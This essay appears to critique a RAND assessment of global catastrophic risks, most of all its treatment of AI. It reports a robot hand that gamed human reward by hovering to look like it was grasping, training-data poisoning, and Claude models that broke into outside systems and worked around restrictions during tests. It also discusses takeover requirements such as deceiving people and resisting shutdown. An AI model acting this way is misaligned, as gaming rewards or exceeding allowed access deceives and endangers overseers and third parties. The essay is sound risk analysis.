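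The main problem with Hellman's range is that it rests on judgments about how leaders would behave in a crisis. His range covers a factor of ten. One of the recent estimates for supereruptions is almost as wide, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years, but it comes from a statistical model of dated deposits. The formula also assumes a constant risk, which is reasonable for a volcano over 30 years but doubtful for nuclear war, where a new leader or treaty could change the risk within months.

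The source of the team's upper figure for nuclear war this century, over 80%, is unclear. The highest estimate in the chapter's table is 54% by 2100, based on Hellman's central rate. His upper rate would give about 90% and may be the source of the team's figure. A range from negligible to over 80% mostly reflects disagreement among experts, so a planner shouldn't take the midpoint as a best guess.

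Hellman's 26% estimate still has some use, because even if it were a hundred times too high, large-scale nuclear war would remain slightly more likely over 30 years than a supereruption.

### Which response suits which danger

Willis and colleagues also put examples of the dangers on a chart to help governments choose a response. The horizontal axis runs from regional harm on the left to global harm on the right. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, and according to their text the better-understood cases are at the bottom.

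The chart sorts scenarios, so one danger can appear in several places. Small asteroids are on the left and large ones are on the right. The chart also lists the local effects of an eruption separately from its effects on the global atmosphere, and natural pandemics separately from intentional ones.

| Part of the chart | Examples | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Small asteroids, local effects of an eruption, storms made worse by climate change | Use existing disaster plans, test them and fill the gaps |
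| Bottom right | Natural pandemics, large asteroids, global effects of a supereruption | Make plans together with other countries |
| The whole right side | The examples above, plus global nuclear war and the crossing of major climate thresholds | Use treaties, international organizations and shared monitoring |
| The top | Intentional pandemics, extreme climate change, AI | Test strategies against many scenarios and choose ones that work reasonably well in most of them |

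The team placed the examples by judgment, not by calculation. The vertical axis also combines the quality of the evidence about likelihood with the quality of the evidence about consequences, which a planner would want to know separately. Scientists know fairly well how often supereruptions happen, but they can only poorly estimate the death toll. With nuclear war, they know what the bombs do but have little idea how likely a war is. These gaps call for different research, and a danger's position on the chart doesn't show which gap it has.

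The most practical advice is for the risks in the bottom left, where FEMA could start work immediately. But an asteroid that destroys one city is not a global catastrophe under the Act. For the dangers that worried Congress most, the advice is largely to cooperate, do more research and prepare for surprises, which is sensible but much harder to budget for.

### Why the overall risk is rising

The team concluded that global catastrophic risk has increased in recent years and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. They reached this conclusion by judging the direction of each danger separately, not by adding up probabilities. They found that the two natural dangers are steady or falling, while nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are rising. They also listed AI as rising, but with deep uncertainty about how fast.

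This is probably right, but the case is stronger for some dangers than for others. For pandemics, the team admit that the change in overall risk is unclear, because vaccines, treatments and detection are improving while outbreaks become more likely. For climate change, they expect cleaner energy and adaptation to help eventually, but not fast enough to reduce the risk within ten years.

Willis and his colleagues identify four factors that influence all the dangers. The first is technological change, which can make pathogens easier to engineer and vaccines faster to develop. The second is weak international governance, as seen in the poor coordination during COVID-19. The third is slow human development, since poor and unstable societies suffer more in a disaster and may be more likely to fall into conflict. The team cite a 2023 United Nations report, which found that progress was weak on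 more than half of the Sustainable Development Goal targets and had stalled or reversed on another 30%.

The last driver is that the dangers affect one another. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war between countries. A war could leave governments unable to deflect an asteroid, and a very large impact might set off a supervolcano. Climate change drives people and animals into new areas, which helps diseases spread.

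These examples are not equally worrying. Some evidence already links climate and disease, since the team reports that a warming climate has helped the Zika and chikungunya viruses become established across the Caribbean and into the southern United States. An asteroid strike just after a nuclear war would require two independent disasters at nearly the same time, and a large impact has only about a 0.0003% chance of happening in 30 years.

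Efforts to reduce the dangers can also conflict. According to the chapter on asteroids, nuclear explosives are the most effective defense against most objects that threaten Earth, which gives governments a reason to keep some. But on any plausible estimate, nuclear war is so much more likely than a large impact that planetary defense is a poor argument for keeping large arsenals.

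## Where AI stood, and how its assessment has held up

Unlike the other five dangers, AI has no physical effect of its own. It can cause a disaster only through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who trusts its output. Willis and colleagues therefore compare it to gas poured on a fire and treat it mainly as a risk amplifier, which makes other dangers more likely or worse, especially those that people create.

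The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute have since described AI in much the same way. Their 2026 briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, lists cyberattacks, faked media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse.

The description fits those cases, but it is a much poorer fit for the possibility that people lose control of AI, because there is no older danger for AI to amplify. The RAND team still listed this loss of control, which they call disempowerment, among existing risks. In their final chapter, though, they concede that AI could pose "entirely unique new risks" in the longer term.

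### How AI could make other dangers worse

The team describe two ways AI could lead to a catastrophe. Someone could use it to help cause one deliberately, or an AI system with influence over something important could fail or pursue a goal nobody intended.

The second route is possible because developers train AI to score well on a measurable target, which is rarely exactly what they want. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the observer like grabbing it. AI can also fail when it meets something unlike its training data. Attackers can cause failures too, in one demonstration by corrupting only 0.1% of the training data. People may not notice these failures, because they often can't see how a system reached its answer and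 tend to trust computers too much.

The RAND team thinks the least likely nuclear scenario is the one from films, in which a badly designed AI system sets off a weapon that nobody meant to use. AI is more likely to mislead the people in charge. A leader might retaliate against an attack that isn't happening, or a government might trust its sensors and AI so much that it tries to destroy an enemy's whole nuclear force in a first strike. Even AI that isn't connected to nuclear systems could add to the danger, for example by helping armies find their rivals' hidden weapons.

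In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) writes that the most serious long-term risk of military AI is its use in nuclear command, control and communications. This is compatible with the team's ranking. Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision doesn't help much if that person is acting on a false alarm.

The team's evidence on pandemics is weaker than it looks. Their main example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery AI for toxicity and got it to propose new chemical weapons. Poisons don't spread from person to person, so the experiment shows that people can use helpful AI to do harm, but not that AI can design a pandemic. The team also stress that an attacker would still have to make the weapon, which takes equipment as well as knowledge.

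RAND's findings on how much AI helps biological attackers are mixed. In an exercise published in January 2024, teams planning a hypothetical biological attack did not produce significantly better plans with a language model than with the internet alone. But in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that safety tests overstate how much hands-on experience an attacker needs, and that newer models can put some of that experience into words. Their evidence came from conversations with models, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. It is still a reason to treat the need for hands-on experience as a smaller obstacle than Willis's team did in 2024.

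For the environment, the team imagine AI that maximizes harvests and speeds up deforestation because nobody told it that forests matter. They also mention energy use, citing an estimate that training one model emitted about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, or 55 times what an average person emits in a year. That is about 270 tonnes, which is nothing on a global scale. (The estimate dates from 2019, so it is no guide to current models either.)

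As a warning about economic systems, Willis and his colleagues cite a software glitch that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day in 2012. AI in markets or power grids could fail faster than people can step in. They argue that whether such a failure becomes a global catastrophe depends more on how fragile and interconnected those systems are than on how advanced the AI is. At a RAND event in early 2024, team member Benjamin Boudreaux suggested that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's control over their own lives.

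AI could also reduce many of these risks by helping people develop vaccines, find asteroids, fight climate change and catch their own mistakes. The team don't weigh these benefits against the harms, and the balance probably differs from one danger to the next. AI doesn't make an asteroid impact more likely, for example, and could help astronomers see one coming. The team describe several ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war but give no specific example of how it could lower it.

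### What set AI apart in the comparison

| Question | The team's answer for AI |
|---|---|
| Worst consequence | Worse nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; unstable societies, economies and infrastructure; possible human disempowerment |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions |
| Quality of evidence | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling |
| Next ten years | Increasing |
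| Ways to prevent it | Build safe systems, pause development until safety protocols exist, keep humans in charge of risky decisions, monitor systems and be able to undo changes |
| Ways to limit the damage or recover | None |

The lack of a likelihood estimate for AI follows partly from treating it as an amplifier of other risks. Nobody has a credible probability for nuclear war, so nobody can calculate how much AI adds to the risk.

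The team's chart of geographic reach and quality of evidence lists AI twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI generally means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though the team note that the term is not well defined. It is unaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. The team class unaligned AGI as a global and poorly understood threat, and write that there is "serious debate" about whether and when it might endanger people.

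They are less consistent about the trend. One table shows AI risk increasing over the next decade, but they write beside it that the uncertainties make any change hard to determine with confidence. They put it better in the report's summary, where only the size of the change is hard to determine. That is compatible with a rising risk and is probably what they meant.

The team also write that technical and logistical options exist for every danger except AI, but their chapter on AI mentions "countless" technical measures, including cybersecurity and new methods of training and testing. They may have meant that none of these is proven, but they count deflecting a large asteroid as an option, and that is unproven too.

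The outlook for policy has become less certain. The team relied heavily on a 2023 executive order that made AI developers share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It remains unclear how well any policy measures work, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar consulted 24 US experts on which look most promising for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026).

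The team's least convincing entry is "not applicable" for response and recovery. If AI mostly amplifies other dangers, many of the disasters it could lead to are already familiar, even if the paths to them are uncertain. Survivors of a nuclear war that began with an AI error would need the same food stocks as survivors of any other nuclear war. If AI brought down the power grid, spare transformers would be as useful as they are after a solar storm.

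Later work at RAND also suggests that people can plan for some AI disasters. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise they ran four times, with players acting as the President's senior security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Many players thought the United States could not respond effectively with its current capabilities. They wanted a way to analyze hostile AI quickly, secure backups for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance.

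The researchers invented the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that such an attack is likely. But backups and response plans belong under response and recovery.

### Could people lose control within 30 years?

The team call the chance of an AI takeover over a period such as 100 years unknowable. They are more definite about the next 30 years, writing that there is "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur". They add that it is unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if AI became supercapable and people lost control of it.

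This is not a finding that a takeover won't happen, least of all for a danger whose evidence the team themselves rate so poorly.

The claim's only footnote cites two works. The first is a news article by Mariana Lenharo about whether AI could be conscious, which has little bearing on the claim. To take power from people, AI would need capability, access and goals that conflict with theirs, but it wouldn't need to be conscious.

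The second is a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that language models suddenly gain new abilities when they reach a certain size. Schaeffer and his coauthors argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right jumps from 3% to 59%.

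That is a good reason to doubt some reports of sudden jumps, but the paper does not address how capable AI will eventually become or whether people will be able to control it. Thirty years of smooth progress could still make AI far more capable. So neither work supports the claim, which rests on the team's own judgment.

Their doubt about how a catastrophe would follow is also hard to reconcile with their framework. If people everywhere permanently lost control over their surroundings, that would count as a catastrophe on the team's own scale for human capability, even if nobody died.

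Many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. The team quote three surveys that asked about the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 (when the question was slightly different) and 5% in 2022. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, and again found a median of 5%. It's hard to know whether such a stable number reflects a settled view, or whether 5% is just what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

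These surveys are about the long run, so they don't directly contradict a claim about 30 years. Another estimate in the same passage comes closer to contradicting it. Eighty people, apparently the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The team can reasonably treat this as opinion, but it is about 25 times the chance of a supereruption in 30 years.

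Experts remain worried about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which they answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. They judged that each of the 24 AI risks they considered had a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. A catastrophic outcome can be far less severe than extinction, so this result doesn't show that experts have become more worried since the earlier surveys.

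The team are also skeptical about AI as an amplifier over this period, seeing "simply inadequate evidence" that what AI adds would lead to global catastrophic risks. But a few pages later they write that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". The two statements are consistent only if AI would continue the damage people already do without amplifying it.

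Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war from AI would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the annual chance of a large nuclear war from Martin Hellman's estimate of 1% to 1.2%. The chance over 30 years would rise from 26% to 30%, and that increase alone would be about twenty times the entire risk of a supereruption. Nobody knows whether the true effect is larger or smaller, or whether AI might reduce the risk, but that uncertainty doesn't justify the team's skepticism.

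### What later evidence adds

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two researchers who had worked on the 2024 assessment, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

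The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, which agrees with the 2024 chapter on nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction by disease, although even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The scenario they took most seriously was the secret mass production of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they called this a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would contribute, so the result is better evidence about the danger of the gases than about the danger of AI.

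In every scenario, AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without humans. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This is much more concrete than the 2024 chapter, where the team described takeover scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". It also sets a much higher bar, since a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from AI could kill billions of people and still not count as extinction.

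The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects instead that once AI had control, it would have plenty of time and would not need an exotic weapon. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This is a fair criticism of a study that looks for a way to kill everyone while people are still in charge. But the objection assumes that AI has already taken control, which is what needs to be shown.

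There is now some direct evidence of AI systems doing things nobody wanted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. One break-in happened in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until at least August.

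In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

These incidents are good evidence for the team's second route and for their warning that errors can be hard to detect, but they fall far short of a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could do so.

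In 2024 the team described existing AI as narrow, with each system limited to a single kind of cognitive task. This was already doubtful, since on the previous page they had described language models that could do many things nobody had trained them to do. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Only months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

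They changed their minds largely because METR, an organization that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the forecast moved this much on one uncertain estimate, it could easily move back. It also concerns what AI will be able to do, and AI could do excellent research without escaping anyone's control.

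But the team's claim covers the period to about 2054. Even if these forecasters' dates are fifteen years too early, AI would surpass the best human researchers more than a decade before that period ends. The claim would then depend on people keeping control of such systems, and the team offered no evidence that they could.
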